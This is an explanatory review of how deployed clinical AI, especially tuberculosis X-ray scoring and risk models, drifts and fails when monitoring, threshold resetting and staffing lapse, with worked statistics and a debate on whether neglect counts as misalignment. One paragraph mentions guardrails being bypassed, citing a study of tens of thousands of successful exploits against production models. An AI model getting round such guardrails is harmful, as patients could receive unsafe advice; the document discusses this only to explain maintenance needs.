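# Safety failures from poorly maintained AI deployments in low-resource settings

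## What maintaining a deployed AI system involves, and what happens without it

AI systems that read X-rays, predict which patients will deteriorate or answer health workers' questions need upkeep after installation. Patients and equipment change, suppliers release new versions, and a system that was safe on its first day can become unsafe without any visible fault. Maintenance means measuring the system's errors, updating or adjusting it, repairing faults, and withdrawing it when it no longer works well enough. This takes staff, money and laboratory tests, and many places that adopt AI are short of all three. Most of the research on the problem comes from health care.

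Suppose a van screens for tuberculosis (TB) in a rural district using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of the disease. Anyone who scores above 40 gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The supplier then installs a new version that gives the same X-rays lower scores, but the van's staff keep the threshold at 40. Fewer people are sent for testing, which looks like good news, but people with TB go home untested. This example is hypothetical, but a real product's scores have shifted in this way. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran stored X-rays from a South African screening camp through successive versions of one product. The share of confirmed cases that a threshold of 40 would miss rose from 11.1% with version 6 to 33.3% with version 7, even though the two versions were about equally good at ranking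 sick people above healthy ones.

### The work and who does it

In a well-staffed hospital the work begins before launch. Staff run the tool on local cases to fix a baseline, a step known as acceptance testing. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* recommends repeating the check at intervals afterwards, more often for tools that carry more risk. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), guidance from a US hospital accreditor and the Coalition for Health AI, gives hospitals a list of recurring tasks:

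- test the tool again regularly, and compare its outputs with known values;
- check that the data reaching it are current;
- follow the outcomes that matter for its particular use;
- report errors and adverse events to the hospital's leaders and to the supplier;
- keep a channel open to the supplier, so that a new version prompts an unscheduled check.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* also calls for a named clinical owner for each tool and a log of which version is running, kept independently of the supplier's. For tuberculosis software, *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recommends running each new version in the background before it affects anyone's care, choosing the threshold again, and keeping a way to return to the old version.

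This maintenance takes staff time. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, propose a dedicated hospital unit of clinicians, administrators, IT staff and biostatisticians, in contact with the model's developers and the regulator. The unit needs biostatisticians because error rates vary even when nothing is wrong. Feng and colleagues suggest using control charts, a tool from manufacturing, in which staff plot the error rate over time, draw limits around its normal range, and investigate when a point falls outside them. Staff waste time on false alarms if the limits are too tight and can miss a real decline for months if they are too loose.

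On paper, the hospital shares the work of maintenance with the manufacturer and the regulator. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator. According to the group, emerging guidance makes the manufacturer primarily responsible for monitoring after launch. Some manufacturers can also agree future changes with the regulator in advance, along with a procedure for reversing an update that makes things worse. Regulators enforce these duties through audits and post-market surveillance, which is the collection and review of safety and performance data after a product is in use, but they do not usually monitor devices continuously themselves. If a clinic never sends outcome data to the manufacturer, the manufacturer cannot count the cases its system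 missed there.

### Basic terms

Most medical AI in use consists of frozen models, whose parameters do not change until somebody installs a new version. A pinned version is a release that a deployment keeps using until someone changes it or the supplier retires it. Freezing protects patients from a bad update, but the model also does not adapt when conditions at the clinic change. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by five radiology societies, tells users to expect a frozen model's performance to decline.

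The usual reason is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Write X for the inputs, such as an X-ray, and y for the condition to be found. Rotalinti and colleagues separate three forms by asking which probability has moved:

- The inputs change, so P(X) is different. In one evaluation they cite, a software update to a mammography machine slightly altered the images, and an AI system that nobody had touched recalled three times as many women.
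- The condition becomes more or less common, so P(y) is different, as when COVID-19 pushed up rates of pneumonia.
- The inputs come to mean something else, so P(y|X) is different. After a vaccination campaign, the same infection carries a different risk of death.

The resulting change in a deployed model's accuracy over time is called performance drift. Several shifts can happen at once, and a fall in accuracy does not by itself show which one caused it. The tuberculosis van fits none of the three, because only the software has changed, not the people or the X-ray machine.

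A threshold is the score above which a system's output triggers an action, in the van's case a sputum test. Together with the model, it determines sensitivity, the share of true cases the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. A lower threshold finds more disease but sends more healthy people for tests, so Chen and colleagues treat setting it as a decision about scarce resources. In a Philippine screening project they cite, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of molecular tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, but also increased the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These figures are rough because most people below the threshold never had a confirmatory test.

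Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 go on to have the event. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients correctly: if a disease becomes twice as common, the sickest may stay at the top of the list while everyone's stated risk is too low, and some patients who now qualify for treatment fall short of the threshold. (CAD scores are not probabilities. When tuberculosis researchers speak of "threshold calibration" they mean choosing the cut-off locally.)

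A guardrail is a safeguard around or inside a model, such as a filter, a refusal rule or a handover to a human. Guardrails matter most for language models, which will answer almost anything. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical decision support systems that use the same model. Such systems give health workers alerts or advice about a particular patient. One system passes a question about a drug interaction to the model and returns the first reply. The other requires the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it will recommend anything. The difference in safety comes entirely from the safeguards around the model, so these need maintenance as well as the model itself.

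### Four forms of neglect

A model becomes outdated when the conditions around it change and it does not. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or start serving a different population while the model keeps applying relationships from its training data. Updating the program is not enough by itself. In the van, the program was new but the number 40 was out of date, so maintainers need to check whether the version, settings and patients still fit one another. Sometimes the owner knows they do not but cannot act. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that licences may forbid a hospital to retrain a proprietary model, or adjust its predicted risks, to suit local patients.

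Without monitoring, nobody compares the outputs with what happened to patients. False alarms still show up as negative follow-up tests, but missed cases leave no trace. A person whose disease is missed goes home, and if she falls ill months later, she may go to another clinic, where nobody connects her illness with the scan. Chen and colleagues point out that a programme that rarely tests people below its threshold cannot establish that a negative result is safe. A poor programme that adopts CAD to save tests therefore needs to use some on apparently healthy people to learn whether CAD is working.

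Guardrails fall out of date partly because people find ways around them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a 2025 study that gathered over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production models. A filter that predates an attack may not stop it. Guardrails also fall out of date without an attacker. A list of dangerous drug combinations omits medicines introduced after it was written, and a rule that forwards hard questions to a doctor fails once the doctor has left the post. In each case, the system gives a fluent answer to a question it should have refused or passed on, and a patient may get the treatment it recommends.

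Without local expertise, a deployment loses what may be its cheapest way of detecting failures. Davis and colleagues observe that the people using a tool may notice it failing before any monitoring system does. To do so, they must know what a right answer looks like and feel entitled to disagree with the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, makes such disagreement less likely. In a clinic where software stands in for a radiologist, there is often no second reading to contradict it, and a wrong score goes straight into a decision about care.

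Monitoring, updates, staffing and guardrails depend on each other. If nobody monitors a system, there is no record of its errors, so nobody has a reason to update it or an argument for paying someone to maintain it. A clinic without an analyst cannot judge whether an update is safe and may reasonably decline it, which leaves the old version running. If the update is installed anyway, nobody resets the threshold. The last guardrail is usually a person, who can catch only the errors they know enough to recognize.

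Neglect does not always cause harm. Rotalinti and colleagues expect models in stable populations to need few updates. Davis and colleagues tracked a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found that its performance remained stable from 2018 into 2022, though it may have declined in the last year. Without such measurements, the owner of a system cannot tell whether its performance is stable.

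### Are these alignment failures?

In AI research, alignment is roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, though researchers disagree about how much the word covers. The narrow definition comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who tries hard but makes mistakes is aligned in this sense. The definition hardly applies to a CAD program, because the program does not try to do anything.

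Scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's AI systems have, so much of the field settles for a looser standard, which the *Singapore Consensus* describes as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The van clearly fails this standard, since its staff intend to find tuberculosis and their equipment now misses more cases.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces misalignment to objectives that miss what people really want and to gaps in information between people and the systems acting for them. Neglect can produce both, which is a better reason to call the resulting failures misalignment than a loose definition. Training fits a model to a measurable proxy for what patients need, and a model that is never updated keeps serving that proxy after the need has changed. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) calls the gap between proxy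 and need proxy failure. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) recounts a familiar example, a US algorithm that used past health spending to measure medical need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. That proxy was wrong from the start, while a neglected model's proxy may become wrong over time, but comparing scores with actual need would reveal either problem. The gap in information can widen for as long as nobody measures the errors.

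Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the prompts, tools and interface around it, and C is the context, including who uses it and who oversees it. B can change even when M is fixed. If oversight is part of what keeps a deployment aligned, letting it lapse changes the alignment of the whole system even though the model's parameters stay the same. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) similarly argues that aligning language models is not a step developers complete once, because rules, norms and known failures keep changing.

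An engineer could fairly call these failures ordinary wear, like a pressure gauge drifting out of adjustment, rather than misalignment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that much AI safety research shares its concern with reliability with aviation and nuclear power, fields that have worked on reliability without discussing machine goals. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to the alignment vocabulary because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people. The term "alignment failure" may also lead people to look for better training methods when a clinic needs a technician two days a month.

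*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), drawing on the system-safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats reliability as a property of a component and safety as a property of the whole system in which it operates. The new program in the van is about as reliable as the old one, but the screening is less safe. Conversely, an unreliable program does little damage if another check catches the people it misses. At the South African camp, symptoms alone were enough to send someone for a sputum test. That check offers limited protection, since almost 80% of confirmed cases in one rural South African study that Chen and colleagues cite had no symptoms.

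So neglect is an alignment failure if "alignment" refers to how a deployment behaves, but not if it refers to what a system is trying to do. The engineer's description seems more natural for narrow tools like CAD. The alignment framing is useful mainly because it draws attention to oversight, since an inspection would normally catch a worn gauge, but here the inspections have lapsed. Whether the subject belongs to AI safety is easier to settle. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI's development and deployment, which covers upkeep whether or not the system has goals.

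### What "low-resource" covers

A low-resource setting is a place short of specialists, money, connectivity or confirmatory tests. This includes clinics in poor countries and underfunded hospitals in rich ones. Davis and colleagues report that small organisations anywhere, with few patients and no data team, cannot separate drift from noise. National wealth does not guarantee that anybody is in charge, either. In an interview for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a radiologist said of Britain's public hospital trusts, "Many trusts still don't have AI committees."

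These deployments can be large. Gavi reports that by December 2024, one South African programme had screened more than 450,000 people with AI-assisted X-rays through 33 mobile clinics. Maintenance is also possible where resources are scarce. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes a tuberculosis programme in Manila that checked its referral rate two weeks after introducing computer-aided detection. The rate was 37.5%, above the programme's ceiling of 35%, so it raised the score threshold for referral from 25 to 28. It also tracked how many of the people it referred tested positive. Both figures take little effort to collect, but neither can reveal people with tuberculosis who score below the threshold.

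### Kinds of evidence

Researchers rarely observe neglected systems directly. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for empirical studies of clinical AI after its development and included 18. Few followed a system in live use, and the live evidence came mostly from high-income settings and leaned towards radiology. Direct observation is difficult partly because a researcher who starts measuring a neglected system's errors has started to monitor it. Most knowledge about neglect therefore comes from less direct studies, which answer different questions.

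| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Calculations from assumed error rates and shifts | How badly could an untended model fail, and how long would staff take to notice? |
| Models replayed on later hospital records | Does accuracy fall as the records get newer? |
| Successive software versions run on the same X-rays | What does an update change when the patients stay the same? |
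| Tests of ageing language models and their guardrails | Which safeguards give way, and to what kind of request? |
| Trials of health workers using AI advice | Do staff notice when the advice is wrong? |
| Case reports of broken or abandoned systems | How did a particular failure happen, and who found it? |
| Deployments with monitoring after launch | What problems does upkeep catch in practice? |
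| Regulators' records and surveys | Who maintains these systems, and which failures reach the authorities? |

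## Calculations of how an untended model fails and how long it takes to notice

A model can go wrong because a disease becomes rarer or more common, even if the program, the X-ray machine and how the disease looks stay the same. We can calculate the size of the error with arithmetic alone.

### When the disease becomes rarer

Suppose a model turns a chest X-ray into a probability of tuberculosis, which ordinary CAD scores are not. Its developers built it at a referral hospital where 10% of patients had the disease. A rural clinic where only 2% have it now uses the model, and one of its patients gets a predicted risk of 20%. Her real risk follows from a rule about odds (the probability of something divided by the probability that it doesn't happen):

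new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

A risk of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Prevalences of 10% and 2% mean odds of 0.111 and 0.0204, and the second divided by the first is 0.184. Her new odds are therefore 0.25 × 0.184 = 0.046, a risk of about 4.4%.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive the rule from Bayes' theorem in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. Intuitively, an X-ray like hers is 2.25 times as common in people with tuberculosis as in people without it, at both the hospital and the clinic. The predicted risk also depends on background prevalence, and the model still uses the hospital's.

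The clinic's staff don't know this, and they send anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more for a sputum test. Assume that this cut-off catches 90% of sick people and correctly rules out 90% of healthy people in both places. Of 1,000 hospital patients, the model flags 90 with tuberculosis and 90 without, so staff run two tests for each case they find. Of 1,000 people at the clinic, it flags 18 with tuberculosis and 98 without, which is more than six tests per case. The number of false alarms is similar, but the clinic's staff find far fewer cases per test. A clinic with few tests may run out of them, or its staff may stop believing the alerts.

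If staff apply the rule and keep the 20% cut-off, only people with an uncorrected estimate of about 58% or more still qualify. That saves tests but misses more cases, so the clinic has to choose its cut-off again.

When a disease becomes more common, the model underestimates risk instead. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that moves from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate to one with 20%. By the rule, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% now has a real risk of 36%. If doctors treat patients whose displayed risk is at least 25%, they wrongly pass over everyone whose displayed risk is between about 13% and 25%.

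Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on real images. They trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and tested them on sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration generally worsened as the class mix moved away from the balanced development data, and cut-offs tuned on the old mix did not suit the new one. Recalibrating with the new prevalence reduced the expected cost of errors by an average of 25% and required no images with a confirmed diagnosis from the new site. Only one of 53 research works that used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

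Correcting the model still requires an estimate of the new prevalence. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) estimates it from a local pilot with known outcomes, then shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale until the average matches the observed rate. When the disease is rare, a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. At 2% prevalence, 200 fully tested people should include four cases but could easily include two or six by chance, and the rule would then put the patient's risk at 2.2% or 6.5%, respectively.

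A clinic without a pilot can estimate prevalence from the model's outputs alone. The usual method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the prevalence and corrects every prediction to match. The average of the corrected predictions becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. Badly calibrated models need this correction most, but in a simulation, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that the estimate got worse as the model's calibration did. Even so, the estimate stayed far closer to the truth than with no correction.

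### When the same X-ray means something else

The rule assumes that the X-rays of both sick and healthy people still look as they did before. Godau and colleagues say their method does not account for changes in how a disease presents or how machines record it.

As an example of the assumption failing, suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 45% of people with tuberculosis and 20% of people without it. At 10% prevalence, someone with the shadow has a 20% risk of tuberculosis, which is what the model has learned to predict. Years of successful treatment then leave many healthy people with scarred lungs, until 45% of people without tuberculosis also have the shadow. The shadow now provides no evidence of the disease, so the real risk for someone who has it is 10%, the same as for everybody else. But prevalence has not changed, so the correction factor is 1 and the rule leaves the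 prediction at 20%.

No other single factor would correct the predictions for both groups. People without the shadow used to have a 7% risk and now have 10%, so the model understates their risk while overstating the risk of people with the shadow. Lowering every prediction would make the model more accurate for people with the shadow but less accurate for those without it. Someone has to collect new X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and refit the model. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) make the general point in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a trained model can perform arbitrarily badly if nothing limits how new data may differ from old.

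### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to show

Suppose next that a clinic screens 1,000 people a month, 1% of whom have tuberculosis, so it sees ten true cases. The sensitivity of its software falls overnight from 90% to 80%. If everyone gets a confirmatory test, staff will see misses rise from an average of one a month to two. But even at 90% sensitivity, two or more misses occur in about one month in four, so a single month with two misses is weak evidence that the software has got worse.

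Distinguishing the two takes about 69 confirmed cases, or seven months. This figure allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 90%, and an 80% chance of noticing if it has fallen to 80%:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

At the old sensitivity, staff would expect about seven misses among 69 cases, and they would raise the alarm at twelve. The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation gives this rule a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity. After 69 cases at the lower sensitivity, the software would have missed about 14 people, seven more than expected.

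The formula treats each case as an independent draw, an assumption that Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list for tests of sensitivity. It also assumes that the fall is sudden and that staff run the test once, at the end. The size of the fall and the size of the clinic make a large difference:

| Situation | Confirmed cases needed | Months |
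|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 69 | 7 |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% instead | 20 | 2 |
| Sensitivity falls to 85% instead | 253 | 25 |
| Fall to 80%, but the clinic screens 200 people a month | 69 | 35 |

All of these rows apply only if the clinic knows its software started at 90% sensitivity. If it has to estimate that figure from its own patients, it needs about 157 cases from before the drop and 157 from after, and each set takes nearly 16 months to collect. A clinic that skipped acceptance testing may therefore be unable to show that sensitivity has changed.

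Davis and colleagues suggest that small clinics pool their data through health information exchanges, which share records between providers. Seven clinics like this one would collect enough cases in a month. Pooling works well for detecting a faulty software update, which affects every clinic at once, but badly for detecting a failing X-ray machine in one clinic, because data from the other six dilute the signal.

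Failures take even longer to notice when the outcomes a model predicts are slow to arrive. For a model that predicts patients' 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues propose also checking how well it predicts five-day survival, as an early warning.

### Missed cases that nobody tests

Now suppose the clinic tests only the people its software flags, as screening programmes usually do. After the fall in sensitivity, it confirms eight cases a month instead of nine and never learns about the other two. If staff calculate sensitivity from their own test results, they get 100% both before and after the fall, because the software flagged every case in their records. The drop from nine confirmed cases to eight would take more than four years to distinguish from chance, and a slight decline in tuberculosis could produce the same drop. Castro and colleagues describe a similar problem with skin cancer.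 Patients get a biopsy only if an examination raises suspicion, so biopsy results do not represent skin lesions in general.

The remedy is to test some people below the threshold, but it works slowly. At an assumed specificity of 90%, about 890 people a month go unflagged, two of whom have tuberculosis. Testing a random 5% of the unflagged people adds about 45 tests a month, and the clinic finds one missed case about every ten months, after some 450 tests.

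Each miss the clinic finds by sampling counts as 20. Over ten months, the clinic confirms 80 flagged cases and finds one miss on average. One miss gives an estimate of 80 out of 100, which is the correct sensitivity of 80%. But there is a 37% chance that ten months of sampling find no misses, which would put the estimate at 100%. Two misses would put it at 67%.

Sampling 20% of unflagged people instead of 5% would find a miss every two and a half months, but it would take nearly 180 tests a month, more than the 107 or so that the clinic uses on the people its software flags. Dolin and colleagues suggest collecting diagnoses where a model is least certain, which here means just below the threshold. If half of the missed people are among the 100 unflagged people with the highest scores, using all 45 monthly tests on that group would find a miss roughly every two months. These tests would not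 find the other half, so the clinic would still need some random tests among people with low scores.

### When treatment makes a good model look bad

Tuberculosis screening is easier to check than many other uses of AI in one respect, because treating a patient doesn't change whether the diagnosis was correct. A forecast is harder to check, because acting on it can change the outcome. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, give the example of a model that predicts HIV infection. If a doctor responds to its warning by prescribing preventive drugs and the patient stays uninfected, the warning looks like a false alarm. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also points out that using a prognostic model can invalidate its predictions.

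Ansari and colleagues simulated the effect with a published model that runs on health records. They assigned treatment to some of the patients the model flagged and erased some of those patients' bad outcomes. They then measured the model's AUROC, a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. It fell below 0.5 because treatment had removed bad outcomes among high-scoring patients, so those that remained were mainly among low-scoring patients.

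In a smaller invented example, 60 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without the model. The model flags 100 patients, including 50 of the 60, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of those 50. The records then show ten deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients and ten among the other 900. Sensitivity appears to be 50% when it is really 83%, and the share of alarms that are correct appears to be 10% when it is really 50%. To correct for this, Ansari and colleagues estimate how many events the model prevented, in this case 40, and add them back, which restores the true figures. They base the estimate on the treatment's effect on the outcome and the numbers of patients treated before and after the model's launch.

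Staff who mistake this effect for decay might discard a model that was saving lives, or retrain it on records in which high-risk patients seem to do well. Davis and colleagues warn that such retraining can remove useful signals from the model.

The correction is hard for a poor clinic to make because it requires an estimate of the effect of treatment, which depends on an untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who does badly. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. Scarcity helps in one way. If treatment is already at capacity, as in a full intensive care unit, the model cannot raise the number of patients treated, and the error from unrecorded factors nearly disappears, provided that those factors bias the estimate equally before and after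 launch. More simply, a clinic that can't act on most of its alerts will see most of the predicted events happen.

Hospitals could avoid the problem by hiding the model's output for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once the tool is part of normal care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examined another option, which is to follow only untreated patients. These are mostly patients with low predicted risk, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model, which can cause false alarms or delay real ones. The approach can still work if staff compare patients with the same predicted risk and if any remaining bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. The team built a cumulative sum control chart, which tracks the running total of small departures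 from expected outcomes. On surgical records, the chart detected that a fixed model for postoperative nausea had lost calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team also simulated how too much trust in a model can delay detection.

A model can also look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) warns that accurate predictions can cause harm. Suppose a crowded ward withholds treatment from patients who are predicted to die. Some die for lack of treatment, and their deaths count as correct predictions. Anyone who monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was working well.

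### Monitoring without outcomes

Some checks don't need diagnoses. Guan and colleagues describe comparing a model's recent inputs (such as patients' ages or image properties), its outputs, and its confidence in those outputs with the same data from a reference period.

These checks have much more data, because the clinic sees only ten cases a month but 1,000 scores. If a software update cuts the share of people flagged from 10.8% to 7%, one month of data is enough to show it, so these checks would catch the kind of update that caused trouble in the tuberculosis van. But if sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and nothing else changes, the number flagged drops from 108 to 107, which nobody would notice. Label-free monitoring can detect changes that affect everyone's scores, but it will probably miss a failure confined to the few people who are sick. It can also miss a change in what the inputs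 mean, such as the one that follows a vaccination campaign, because the inputs may look the same.

An alarm of this kind does not identify its cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes software that narrows it down by estimating the new prevalence, adjusting the comparison for it, and checking whether the two periods still differ. If they do, the images themselves have changed; otherwise, a change in prevalence explains the alarm.

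A programme that tracks 20 measurements and tests each one every month at the 5% level should expect one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical procedures that control false alarms across many tests at once. Other alarms reflect real changes that matter little. The clinic may start to see younger patients, whom the model handles just as well. Davis and colleagues note that a change in inputs may not call for an update unless accuracy suffers enough to matter clinically.

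Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a way to monitor a radiology model on individual patients by attaching a confidence score to each output, so that the radiologist knows whether to proceed, look more closely or get a second opinion. Unnecessary warnings add to the radiologist's work and may reduce trust in the system. Many low-resource clinics have a larger problem, because they have no radiologist to act on the warnings.

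### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests. Staff would first test whether the data have changed since launch. If so, they would test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, then look for the groups of patients most affected. Everyone would know the error rates beforehand and another analyst could repeat the test, which regulators want. They also consider models that keep updating themselves, but these need frequent confirmed outcomes and are hard to audit because the version keeps changing.

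The main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is the shortage of confirmed outcomes. Without them, a clinic can test only inputs and scores, and those tests would miss the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A clinic that tests after one month, with ten confirmed cases, has only about a 12% chance of detecting that fall. Staff who read "no significant change" as "no change" would therefore miss it about 88% of the time. A test result is of little use to them unless it is reported with the size of fall that the test could have detected.

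Still, clinics that ran such tests would help show how often real systems drift, which no calculation can supply. The fall of ten percentage points was an assumption, and the harm depends on how often such a fall happens. The clinic that tests everyone would miss about seven extra people a year before noticing if it happened every year, or about seven in ten years if it happened once a decade. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, so much of what researchers know about the rate of drift comes from running old models on later hospital records.

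## Models replayed on later hospital records

In a replay, researchers train a model on older records, freeze it, and score it on each later month or year, as if a hospital had used it throughout. Because the records already contain the outcomes, researchers can measure how a model performs ten years after training without waiting ten years. Zhou, Chen and Lipton, in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compare the method to backtesting, in which investors test a trading rule on past prices.

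Most developers instead mix patients from all years, train on some and test on the rest, so the model never has to predict the future. Of 23 papers that Zhou and colleagues checked from a 2022 conference on machine learning for health, 21 ignored dates in this way. Mixing the years makes a model look better than it is. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict deaths in intensive care. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.82 on shuffled records but averaged 0.76 on years later than the training data.

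### What a replay measures

A replay keeps the model fixed while the patients, their treatment and the way staff record it all change. It measures how quickly the model's performance declines, but not how many patients are harmed. Nobody acts on the predictions, so treatment prompted by them cannot make a good model look bad, as it can in live use. But without staff involved, a replay cannot show whether a nurse would have noticed an odd score or whether doctors had stopped reading the alerts. It also uses complete, tidied records. In live use, a blood result may arrive after the model has made its prediction, and Davis and colleagues warn that such differences in timing can change performance.

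Part of the drop in a replay occurs because models usually do worse on any patients outside their training data, even patients from the same month. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* reports figures that help separate this effect from ageing. Its model, for cancer patients at one hospital, had an AUROC of 0.763 on its training patients, 0.724 on other patients from the same period, and 0.663 on later patients. Only the drop of 0.061 between the last two groups could be due to the passage of time, and some of that may be chance.

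### Slow decline

Guan and colleagues summarise a replay of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals, dated 2016 to 2018. Four models predicted on arrival whether emergency patients would die in hospital. The models stayed effective for over a year after training, but their performance declined gradually and they would eventually have needed retraining. Cross-validation, the usual check in which developers repeatedly hold back part of the training data, was a poor guide to how long the models would stay effective.

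Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) measured a similar decline in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*. They trained five models on 157,196 heart operations in the UK from 2012 to 2016, then tested them on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. According to the trend lines they fitted, the AUROC of XGBoost, the model with the best overall score, fell from 0.843 to about 0.825 over those 27 months. This means that when the model compared a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died about 84 times in 100 at the start and 82 or 83 times at the end. The random forest's AUROC fell by about 0.010 and the neural network's by about 0.038.

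These changes are small, although the paper reports strong statistical evidence for them. To compare early 2017 with early 2019, the team ran its significance test on 1,000 resamples of the same patients, and with enough resamples almost any difference becomes significant. The team also extended the trends to 2030, a long way for lines fitted to 27 months of data, and projected a clinically significant loss of usefulness for the neural network but not for XGBoost.

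EuroSCORE, an older model that surgeons use to estimate the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated that risk over a decade. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

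An error of that size can hide bad care. Suppose a hospital with typical patients had a death rate of 5% in 2011, nearly twice the average. Anyone who compared that rate with the 7.6% that EuroSCORE predicted would have concluded that the hospital was doing well.

### Ranking outlasts calibration

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) reports on seven models that predicted which patients would develop a sudden kidney injury in hospital. The models were trained on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested on each of the next nine years. They continued to rank patients by risk about equally well, with an AUROC of around 0.75, but all seven increasingly overstated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on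 average would overstate risk by about a quarter.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a heart-disease model began to overpredict slightly as disease rates in UK primary care fell. Overprediction is common in these studies because the outcomes became rarer, and its main harm is unnecessary tests and treatment. Where a disease is becoming more common, a model would instead underpredict.

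It is less clear whether some kinds of model keep their calibration better than others. In the kidney study, overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, concludes that regression models need checking more often. However, one of its regression models, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, drifted about as little as the random forest.

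Other studies found the reverse, with logistic regression staying better calibrated than other models. These studies often report the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. If the slope is 0.71 and the model puts one patient's odds at ten times another's, the real ratio is only about five. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a slope near 1 on later patients, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. In the UK heart-surgery replay, logistic regression was the only model without a significant loss of calibration. Because studies disagree about which algorithms stay calibrated, a hospital cannot rely on its choice of algorithm to avoid maintenance.

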